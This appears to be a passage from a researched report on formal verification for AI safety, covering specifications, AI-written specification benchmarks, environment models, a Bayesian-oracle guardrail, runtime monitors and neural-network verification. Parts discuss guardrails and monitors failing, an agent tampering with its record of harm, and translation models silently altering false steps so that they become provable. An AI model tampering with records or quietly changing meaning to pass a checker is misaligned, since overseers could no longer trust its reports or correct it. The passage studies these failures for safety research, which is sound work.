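Developers can also use a specification during training. A program converts the specification, written as a formula, into a reward for satisfying it, so nobody has to tune the reward by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes this for a warehouse delivery agent, with the formula "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions".

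Ideally, such training would guarantee that, after a stated amount of experience, the agent very probably has a policy nearly as good as the best one. Learning theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such a guarantee can cover all environments only for "finitary" formulas, whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. "Always" and "eventually" without a deadline are not finitary.

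For example, suppose the robot must choose one of two aisles, use it forever and never crash. One aisle is safe. In the other, each pass carries a one-in-N chance of a crash, so a crash is certain over endless passes. Yet if N is a million, the robot can drive through the bad aisle 10,000 times and still have a 99% chance of seeing no crash. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no amount of experience fixed in advance is enough to reliably identify the safe aisle. A finite horizon of H passes removes this difficulty, because the bad aisle then adds at most H/N to the chance of a crash, which is negligible when N is too large for the robot to detect the danger.

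*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several methods that nevertheless train agents on unrestricted LTL. The first, from 2014, translated formulas into rewards incorrectly, as later researchers showed with counterexamples. Its successors fixed the translation, but they are correct only as certain training settings approach a limit that no actual run can reach.

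Discounted logics avoid the impossibility result by giving later events less weight. Delgrange points to one that keeps much of LTL's expressive power and is PAC-learnable. But if each decision counts 0.1% less than the one before, a collision 10,000 decisions from now (about 17 minutes at ten decisions per second) has only 1/22,000 of the weight of a collision now. A designer who needs an undiscounted "always" can instead use a shield computed from a known environment model, because the impossibility result applies only to agents that must learn the dangers from experience.

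### Pedestrians and other things without a definition

Nobody can define a person in pixels, so engineers can instead represent a person in the environment model as an object with a position and a speed. The requirement on the camera network is then G(person within 3 m → person reported within 3 m). This is precise enough for a proof about the rest of the robot, but no program can evaluate it from the camera image alone because it refers to where people really are. Testers need another source for those positions, such as human labels or a laser tracker.

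The people who write the labelling instructions write part of the specification when they decide whether a driver inside a forklift cab or a reflection in a glass door counts as a person.

A cruder solution is to replace "person" with something broader that a sensor can measure. If the robot treats every object taller than 10 cm as a person, it no longer has to recognise people, but it will brake for boxes and still miss a worker's hand resting on the floor.

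### Harm

Harm is harder to define than a pedestrian, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal definition. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others. It also requires a utility for each outcome and a default utility, roughly what the person could normally expect. At its core, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

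1. The person's outcome is worse than the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" is used here in the technical sense defined by Halpern. Suppose one robot knocks a shelf onto a worker's foot, and a second robot would have done so a moment later. The worker would have been injured even without the first robot, so under a simple "but for" test the first robot did not cause the injury. Halpern's definition allows the analyst to hold fixed what the second robot actually did, which was not to hit the shelf. With that fixed, the worker would not have been injured without the first robot's action, so the first robot caused the injury.

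The default utility separates harming from failing to help. A worker is no worse off than the default if the robot doesn't bring them a free coffee, but is worse off if it loses their insulin. Somebody has to choose the default, though, and that choice can determine whether an event counts as harm. If the robot blocks a corridor and a worker waits 30 seconds, the delay is harmful only if workers are entitled to a clear corridor.

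Using the definition in a proof raises further problems. An LTL formula describes one run at a time, while the definition compares the actual run with runs that never took place, so the environment model must be right about those too. Harms to several people also have to be combined, and a follow-up paper, *Quantifying Harm*, shows that adding up everyone's expected harm can give unacceptable answers. For instance, enough 30-second delays would outweigh a broken arm.

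Engineers mostly specify physical injury through measurable substitutes. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, for example, limits the force and pressure that a robot working beside people may exert on each region of the body. A verifier can handle a limit in newtons, but such a limit covers injuries like bruises and does not cover harms like the loss of a person's insulin.

### How well AI systems write specifications

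AI systems increasingly write both the specification and its proof. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but several academic studies suggest the same thing.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn 581 programming problems in ordinary English into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid input and correct output in a test set and rejected every invalid input and wrong output. Many of the bad examples came from programming contestants who had tried to break each other's programs.

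Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, and the best open-weight model on 25.5%. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. The problems were seldom too hard. The researchers also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to write ordinary programs for 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong, and it wrote correct programs for 153 of them.

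A similar gap appears when AI translates mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 that translated textbook theorems into Lean. In the study's first version, which had 400 entries, 89.5% of the translations compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, but two AI judges agreed that only 60.5% were faithful. In a revised version with 227 statements, the figures were 87.2% and 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected.

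Error messages from Lean raised the share of the agent's outputs that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but raised the share that were faithful by only 27.2. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, illustrates one reason for this gap. When a student multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes, Lean could not compile a faithful translation, so the system's repair loop corrected the student's mistake. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18% of incorrect steps, compared with 2% of correct ones.

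Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, looked for such corrections systematically. They altered each of 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions to make it false. A faithful translation of a false step is a false formal statement, so if a prover can prove the translation, the translator has changed the meaning. One altered step read "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The translation model Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became vacuously true and provable. All four models trained specially for translation often made such corrections, and the one best at translating correct steps made the most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer.

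Verification also requires an accurate description of the software. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a language for modelling programs with many interacting parts. They compared each description with recorded runs of the real code and checked whether it had the properties the system should have. The descriptions violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties, partly because the models left out or misstated the assumptions that make progress possible.

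The team reran the test on newer models and reported the results in *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers. Syntax scores were near 100%, but conformance to the real code averaged about 46% and correctness of the required properties about 41%. When asked to model the data store Etcd, Claude reproduced a specification from the appendix of the research paper on Raft, the algorithm that Etcd implements. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, a server kept another server's old vote alongside the new one, whereas the real code overwrites the old vote.

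These scores are for AI models working without an agent's tools. *Specula* (2026) describes the same team's agent, which gets full marks for conformance and required properties. The agent replays every violation it finds in the formal model on the real code, so it can recognise errors that exist only in the formal model. Full marks still cover only the behaviour that the recorded runs exercised.

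Newer models also translate theorems better. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and an AI judge accepted 83.3% of the statements from each. The judge rejected 54 translations that compiled, but two other AI systems reviewed these rejections and classed only four as translation errors. They attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge, defects in the original statements, or both. These findings call for some caution because Opus 5.5 helped review its own work and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. Still, a fallible judge becomes less useful as translators improve. If it misjudges 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% are bad.

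### Exposing a bad specification

The easiest check is for vacuity. The engineer uses the verifier to try to prove that the assumptions contradict each other, or that the requirement is true whatever the system does. If either proof succeeds, the specification doesn't constrain the system. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. Swapping two quantifiers changes the theorem into the claim that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because both can be the same point. For G(accepted → F delivered), the engineer should also use the model checker to look for a run in which the robot accepts a job. If there is none, the requirement never applies.

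Vacuity tests catch only the crudest mistakes. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written specifications whose programs Verus had accepted. Vacuity tests flagged 104 of them, but only 42.3% of the 7,081 also passed a set of input and output examples and a comparison with a reference specification. The true share of good specifications may be higher, because more than half of the rejected specifications were rejected only because an attempt to prove them equivalent to the reference failed.

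Known-bad examples catch more specification errors than good examples do. For the robot, these are the designs that were wrongly accepted earlier, such as the robot that stays parked, the one that refuses every job and the one that delivers a single parcel. The specification has to reject all of them and accept a robot that works well. Testing with only good examples overstates how well the author wrote the specification. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58% without the bad examples. In a case from Wang and colleagues, a program had to return the shortest list in a collection, but its specification constrained only the length of the answer. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the specification would have accepted [9], which has the right length but is not in the collection.

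Engineers can also test a specification by deliberately breaking the system. If they delete the braking command and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't depend on braking. They can test their examples by changing the specification instead. Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to sound specifications, and their examples caught 81.8% of them. The examples caught none of the 72 changes that demanded more of the program's output than the original, because all the correct outputs came from one existing program that already met the extra demands. Similarly, recordings of a robot that always uses the left aisle can't reveal that a specification wrongly forbids the right aisle.

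Independent review catches some errors that automatic checks miss, provided the reviewer is independent of the specification's writer. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong. Reference specifications need review as well. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 references for closer review and found probable defects in 36. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

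Two people can also write the specification separately and use a verifier to try to prove that each version implies the other. If the proof fails, they may have understood the request differently. For a model of existing code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

The manager can take part without reading any logic. A model checker can produce runs that the specification allows, and the engineer can show them as short animations. In one, the robot stops in a doorway and a worker walks into the robot. The formula permits this because the robot isn't moving. If the manager objects, the engineer has to add a rule about where the robot may stop.

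## Modelling the world the system acts in

The environment model determines which executions of the robot are possible, and the specification determines which of those are acceptable. If the model limits workers to 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, a proof does not cover a worker who runs. The engineer has to decide which possibilities the model should allow, and whether to give each one a probability or leave the probabilities unspecified.

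### Four kinds of environment model

A finite transition system lists the states of the world and the states that may follow each one. A doorway might have the states "closed", "open and empty" and "person in the doorway". When several states may come next, the model does not include their probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and the verifier has to check every branch. The corridor model behind the robot's shield is a finite transition system. Such models can be used to check whether something can happen, but they are little use for rare events. If the brakes may fail, the verifier reports a run in which they fail and the robot hits somebody, however unlikely that failure is.

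A Markov decision process (MDP) adds probabilities. In each state the system picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each next state. Suppose a worker steps out on one in 1,000 of the robot's passes by a blind corner, and the camera network misses one worker in 1,000. If these events are independent, the robot hits someone on one pass in a million. A model checker can do such calculations for millions of states and find the highest collision probability under any choice of actions. In an MDP, earlier history matters only through the current state, so if many workers leave at the end of a shift, the engineer has to include the time of day in the state.

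Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so an interval MDP replaces each with a range. Site records might show that a worker steps out once in every 500 to 2,000 passes, and that the camera misses one worker in every 200 to 2,000. The verifier works backwards from the collision and, at each step, shifts as much probability as the ranges allow towards the most dangerous next state. Here the worst case is one collision in 100,000 passes, ten times the earlier figure. The ranges do not cover events the engineer left out or links between events, so if dim light makes workers both harder to see and more likely to stray, the model has to include the lighting.

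Hybrid models combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Differential equations describe how the robot moves between decisions, and each decision can change its acceleration. The machine-checked proof of the stopping rule uses such a model. A model that records positions only every 0.1 s could miss a collision, because the tip of a forklift's fork moving at 5 m/s travels half a metre between records. But hybrid models can be vacuous in their own way. If a badly written model lets the controller decide after 0.1 s, then after another 0.05 s, then 0.025 s and so on, infinitely many decisions fit into 0.2 s. A proof that the robot "never" hits anyone then covers only those 0.2 s.

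Most real systems need a mixture of models, so Ammann's thesis for ARIA aims for a common language in which engineers can combine differential equations, Markov processes and hybrid models.

### Known odds and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. A manufacturer that has tested thousands of brake pads knows the odds that one will wear out within a year. Nobody knows the odds that a worker will step in front of a robot, and those odds may change once workers learn that the robot always stops.

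Assigning equal probabilities doesn't express this kind of ignorance. If the engineer assumes that a worker is equally likely to turn left or right at each of 20 junctions, the probability of turning left every time is about one in a million, although a worker whose route runs that way may do so every day. If the engineer leaves the choice nondeterministic, the verifier has to check that case too. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling each person this way, as a set of possible behaviours, and checking the specification against all of them. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be a general AI system.

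A conservative over-approximation is a model that allows everything the world can do, and possibly more. If a robot is safe in every run of such a model, it is also safe in reality. The model can be imprecise and still be true. For example, if the robot brakes at between 2.1 and 2.6 m/s², depending on tyre wear, the model can assume only that it brakes at 2 m/s² or more.

This generosity causes false alarms and slows the robot. The engineer also has to know which assumption is cautious for each hazard. Weak brakes are worse for a person in front of the robot, but strong brakes may throw a parcel off the robot or cause the robot behind to run into it. A model for those hazards also needs an upper limit on braking.

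### How model error adds up

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues also limits the error in a proved probability. Let ε be the largest amount by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. If the model and the world start in the same state, their random outcomes can be paired so that they diverge with probability at most ε at each step, and so remain in the same state as each other for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Until they diverge, a failure in one is a failure in the other, so their probabilities of failure within n steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than nε.

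For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this comes to 0.095. If a verifier proves that the failure probability in the model is at most one in a million, the engineer can conclude only that the real probability is at most about 9.5%. The robot makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds, so to keep the contribution of model error to one in a million over that time, ε would have to be about one in a billion.

The calculation makes the worst-case assumption that every discrepancy leads to a collision. But an error about the colour of a box is harmless, and so is almost any error while the robot is parked. An interval model can record how large the error is in each state, and the verifier can then calculate how much damage it could do there.

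A conservative model also makes the error easier to measure, because the engineer no longer needs exact probabilities, only how often something happens that the model rules out. By the formula for failure-free testing, 3 billion steps without such an event would show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in a billion steps. Fifty robots running continuously, each making ten decisions a second, would take that many steps in about 70 days. But the formula requires independent observations, and these are not independent, because a floor that is dry now will probably be dry a tenth of a second later, and all 3 billion decisions cover only about 70 days of weather.

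### Learning the model and measuring its error

Engineers cannot write every model by hand, so some researchers train a model on recorded experience and then measure how wrong it is. Delgrange, who proposed the formula-based rewards described in the section on specifications, developed such a method with Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez in 2022 and 2023. A neural network maps each observation to one of a finite number of abstract states, and training fits an MDP to the transitions between them. This MDP is small enough for a model checker to analyse. The researchers use recorded steps to estimate the model's average errors in predicting the reward and the next abstract state.

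The value of a policy can differ between the model and the world by at most roughly the sum of these two errors divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.999, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 1,000, so an average error of 0.0001 in predicting the next state again becomes 0.1. Measuring so small an error also takes a lot of data. By a standard statistical inequality, estimating an average to within 0.0001 with 99% confidence can take about 265 million independent samples.

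The limit also applies only on average over the situations in the data. Delgrange's 2026 paper describes an agent that trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a promising shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it includes no forklifts there because the agent has hardly ever visited. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of model error often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. He proposes updating the estimates continuously and treating poorly explored routes as uncertified until the agent has collected more data.

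In the system Delgrange's paper proposes, a language model would respond to a blocked warehouse corridor by writing a new environment model as a small program, and a model checker would verify the agent's task against it. The model checker can find contradictions in the program, but only further observation can show whether the program matches the warehouse. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the combined system.

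### Weighing every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for AI systems that uses many theories about the world instead of a single learned model. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and the guardrail uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of theories that predict the observations well. Before each action, it looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts harm. If the predicted probability of harm is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

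Suppose the robot plans to speed past a side door at night. Theory A, which has a prior weight of 90%, says that nobody uses the door. Theory B, which has the other 10%, says that a cleaner comes through on one night in five and that the speeding robot would hit them. After ten quiet nights, Bayes' rule reduces B's weight to 1.2%. The weighted average of the two predictions is then a 0.24% chance of harm, so a guardrail that uses this average with a threshold of 1% would let the robot speed. A guardrail that uses B's prediction instead would put the chance of harm at 20% and block the action.

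The engineer chooses a cut-off α, and a theory stays on the shortlist as long as it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The main theorem shows that if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the shortlist. As long as it stays there, the highest harm prediction on the shortlist is at least the true probability of harm.

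With α at 1%, the guardrail drops B after the eleventh quiet night. If B is true, the probability of eleven quiet nights in a row is 8.6%, which is below the theorem's limit of about 10% for these numbers.

This theorem holds even when the observations are not independent. If they are independent draws from a fixed distribution and no two theories are identical, a different theorem shows that, after enough data, the guardrail needs to consult only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. That theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

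Both theorems require that the theories form a finite or infinite list, and that the true theory is on it with some prior weight. Each theory must also assign a probability to harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to derive that probability from a definition of harm in ordinary language, and how to compute the weights efficiently for realistic theories.

In a simulated game used to test the guardrail, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times and tries to earn high rewards, but a reward above a limit causes an explosion that ends the game. The guardrail considers 1,024 equally weighted theories about the rewards, one of which is always true. Keeping the true theory on the shortlist with 99% certainty would require α to be below about one in 100,000. At very low values of α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. At high values,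 explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. So even when its conditions hold, the theorem does not guarantee a useful compromise between safety and performance.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects, more fundamentally, that we can know the true theory is on the list only by establishing that at least one of the theories correctly models everything relevant to harm. The theorem was supposed to solve that problem. If the true theory is missing, the bound no longer applies. Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data the weight then shifts to the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be closest overall because it predicts thousands of ordinary nights well, and still be wrong about the one accident.

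The objection is much less serious for the side door. An engineer can list theories in which the cleaner comes on 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% of nights, and one of them will be nearly right about how often the door opens. Nobody knows how to write such a list for everything that could follow from an email.

### Detecting that the model has failed

Engineers can also check the model while the system is running. If the model's minimum braking deceleration is 2 m/s² and the wheel sensors measure 1 m/s² during a full stop, a monitor can immediately raise the alarm and switch the robot to the wet-floor stopping rule.

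The alarm may still come too late. The robot detects a wet floor only when it brakes, and by then it may have only the 1.31 m that the dry-floor rule requires instead of the 2.41 m needed on a wet floor. The designer can have it brake briefly at intervals while the aisle is clear, or assume the floor is wet until a test shows otherwise. Both options slow deliveries.

Probabilities take longer to check, because a single rare event doesn't contradict the model. Suppose that in the model a worker steps out on at most one pass in 1,000, and the engineer worries that the real rate is five in 1,000. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 5, the ratio of the two rates, each time a worker steps out, and by 0.995/0.999 after every uneventful pass. A score of 1,000 is a good level for the alarm, because if the model is right, the chance of ever reaching it is at most one in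 1,000, however long the robot runs. If the real rate is five in 1,000, the alarm typically comes after about 1,700 passes. For rates of one and five in a million, it takes about 1.7 million passes, and by then several of the events that the monitor was meant to warn about will have happened.

A monitor therefore works best on conditions that the system can measure often and before they cause harm, such as floor friction, lighting and the number of people nearby. It also needs data that has not been tampered with. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Until the agent first tampers, the theory that predicts actual harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, and with a low enough α both very probably stay on the shortlist. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block it before it happens.

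### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Researchers disagree about whether such models could support guarantees for powerful AI systems. The answer may depend on whether the task is bounded or open-ended. The warehouse robot's task of never touching a person while moving is bounded. A company's purchasing agent has an open-ended task if it must never cause serious harm through anything it orders or writes.

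The philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988) that a proof can establish properties of an abstract program but not of a physical machine running it. How a machine will behave is a question of cause and effect, which people can answer only from experience. Fetzer is right about the robot, but engineers who have measured its brakes may still have strong grounds for confidence, though not certainty. For the purchasing agent, nobody can list the physical facts they would have to measure.

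Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, extends the objection from the machine to its surroundings. Engineers proved properties of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson argues that most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, for which scientists have neither complete rules nor complete measurements. He thinks precisely predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

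This argument goes too far in the robot's case, because the stopping rule depends only on how fast a worker can move, not on the worker's cells or intentions. It is a strong argument about the purchasing agent, because the effects of an email depend on who reads it, what they believe and whom they tell, and those effects have no limit as simple as a maximum walking speed.

By contrast, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that physical, digital and social systems can all have precise formal models. They also argue that provable safety is the only way to guarantee controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds.

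The "only path" claim is persuasive if a guarantee means a proof, but it does not show that such a proof is achievable. A fence can keep people away from the robot without any proof about its software. For the purchasing agent, the claim about precise models of social systems most needs support and is also the least plausible.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replies that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Another participant objects that nobody could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure from fundamental physics without experiments on water.

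The robot would benefit little from a final theory of physics. Replacing Newton's mechanics with relativity changes the robot's predicted stopping distance from 2 m/s by less than the width of a proton, and engineers measure friction instead of deriving it from particle physics. The purchasing agent would not benefit much either, because such a theory would not reveal what a supplier will do with a chemical.

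Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems to make proofs possible. For a machine that synthesises DNA, he suggests that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that engineers prove the machine makes nothing else. The proof then needs no model of the human body. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers can't make new ones without its approval.

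Another participant in the discussion points out that this is hard to extend to software that acts on the open internet. A program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Its designers can prove what the program sends, but to prove that it does no damage they would need a model of every system it might reach. The purchasing agent has the same problem because it deals with hundreds of suppliers' websites.

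Ammann's early 2025 paper *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model has to be conservative rather than exact, and that monitors can detect when it fails. To illustrate a useful simplification, Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but three extra springs in the simulation imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most human players. The approximation had no certified error bound, so a monitor would have to check it during play.

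Ammann limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots. These limits largely settle the dispute over the two tasks. The robot is a good candidate, but the purchasing agent would need a much narrower job, such as ordering approved goods from approved suppliers on a fixed form.

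Researchers still disagree about whether viruses can be modelled well enough for formal verification. Ammann would check whether any protein of the virus could help it enter a human cell, rather than simulate a whole body, and would reject every virus for which this can't be ruled out. This would also exclude some useful gene therapies. The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers such modelling "wildly past the state of the art", partly because it requires quantum chemistry. Ammann's test would still need a proof that it misses no route into a cell, which nobody has produced.

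In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware" and dismisses the idea that conservative models could be both sound and useful. The robot's stopping rule is a counterexample. He also argues that monitoring would be pointless if the approach's advocates really believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and the monitor checks those assumptions. It is harder to answer his complaint that advocates stress closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and powerful general AI when they discuss importance.

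Another commenter asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. One suggestion was to assume that a person is safe from manipulation by any message shorter than some unknown number of bits. In a related idea from Ammann's essay, an AI that must prove its answer is the only correct one can only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit with which to influence anyone. That could work for a calculation with a unique solution, but a purchasing agent that negotiates by email can write countless acceptable messages. The commenter asked how much economically valuable work would still be possible under such a restriction.

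Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible. This is true, but the assumptions can still be false. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That doesn't follow, because such an AI needs to find only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan in advance.

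Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA is more cautious about complex systems. It still aims for certified control of physical infrastructure, but suggests that verification in areas such as climate, epidemics and the economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, but not that the epidemic will follow the model.

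## Verifying neural networks and the controllers built from them

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Engineers can therefore prove theorems about the network even though nobody wrote its rules. These theorems usually have the form "for every input x in a region X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y". For a network that gives collision-avoidance advice, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and Y might contain every output except "clear of conflict". A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

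### A proof by hand

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their non-linear function. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the tiny network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 on y. Since x and −x can't both be positive, this bound is looser than necessary, and it is too weak to prove the property. The verifier gets a better bound by splitting the problem on the sign of x. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

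Linear bound propagation proves the same property without a split, because it bounds each ReLU by a straight line instead of a constant. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. Therefore y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel because the bounds keep their dependence on x, which interval arithmetic discards.

Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough to prove a true property. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0 for negative x, x itself up to 0.5, and 0.5 for anything larger. To bound y from above, the verifier replaces the subtracted ReLU with a line that never rises above it, such as α(x − 0.5), where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The best choice, α = ½, gives only y ≤ 0.75. To prove y ≤ 0.6, the verifier has to split on the sign of x. For negative x, the output is 0. For all other x, the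 first ReLU equals x, and α = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it tests some inputs for a counterexample, splits the problem at one ReLU or divides the input region, and repeats the process on each part. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier always reaches the right answer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that completeness requires branch and bound, whose running time can grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier uses only the bounds, so it is faster but may leave a true property unproved.

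### Why exact verification is hard

A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 combinations of signs. Good bounds eliminate most of them in practice, but there is probably no method that is fast for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired some flaws in the proof. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for thousands of scheduling, packing and logic problems, none of which has a known fast method.

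The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network's first output adds up such neurons for all clauses, so it is 0 exactly when every clause holds. Because the inputs could also be fractions such as 0.5, the network needs a second output that adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for every variable. For inputs between 0 and 1, this expression is 0 only when the variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether both outputs can be 0 at once can therefore solve the puzzle.

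Verification can be hard even for shallow or narrow networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it is hard with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is also hard with a single input and four neurons per layer, provided the network can have many layers. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) folds the number line in half at zero, and each further fold can double the number of straight pieces in the output.

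Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but a proof that none exists may have to deal with exponentially many cases. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that deciding whether a network has no counterexample is coNP-complete. Most complexity theorists believe that such problems don't always have short proofs.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu had compressed a table of more than 2 GB into 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angles between the two aircraft and their speeds, and its five outputs are scores for the possible pieces of advice.

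Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU temporarily have the wrong output, then repairs it. Only if repeated repairs fail does it split the problem into two cases, according to the sign of the ReLU's input. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds on the variables often determined which case applied to each of the others. The general-purpose solver Z3 answered none of the eight simple test questions when given four hours for each, while Reluplex answered every one within 93 seconds.

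Harder properties took much longer to check. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It also found counterexamples to a related property in 35 networks, but these were acceptable. The networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice, and the property was too strict to allow for this.

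Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2025, eight teams took part, and there were 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and there were 30 sets. Three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them (Ladner, Kaulen et al., *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

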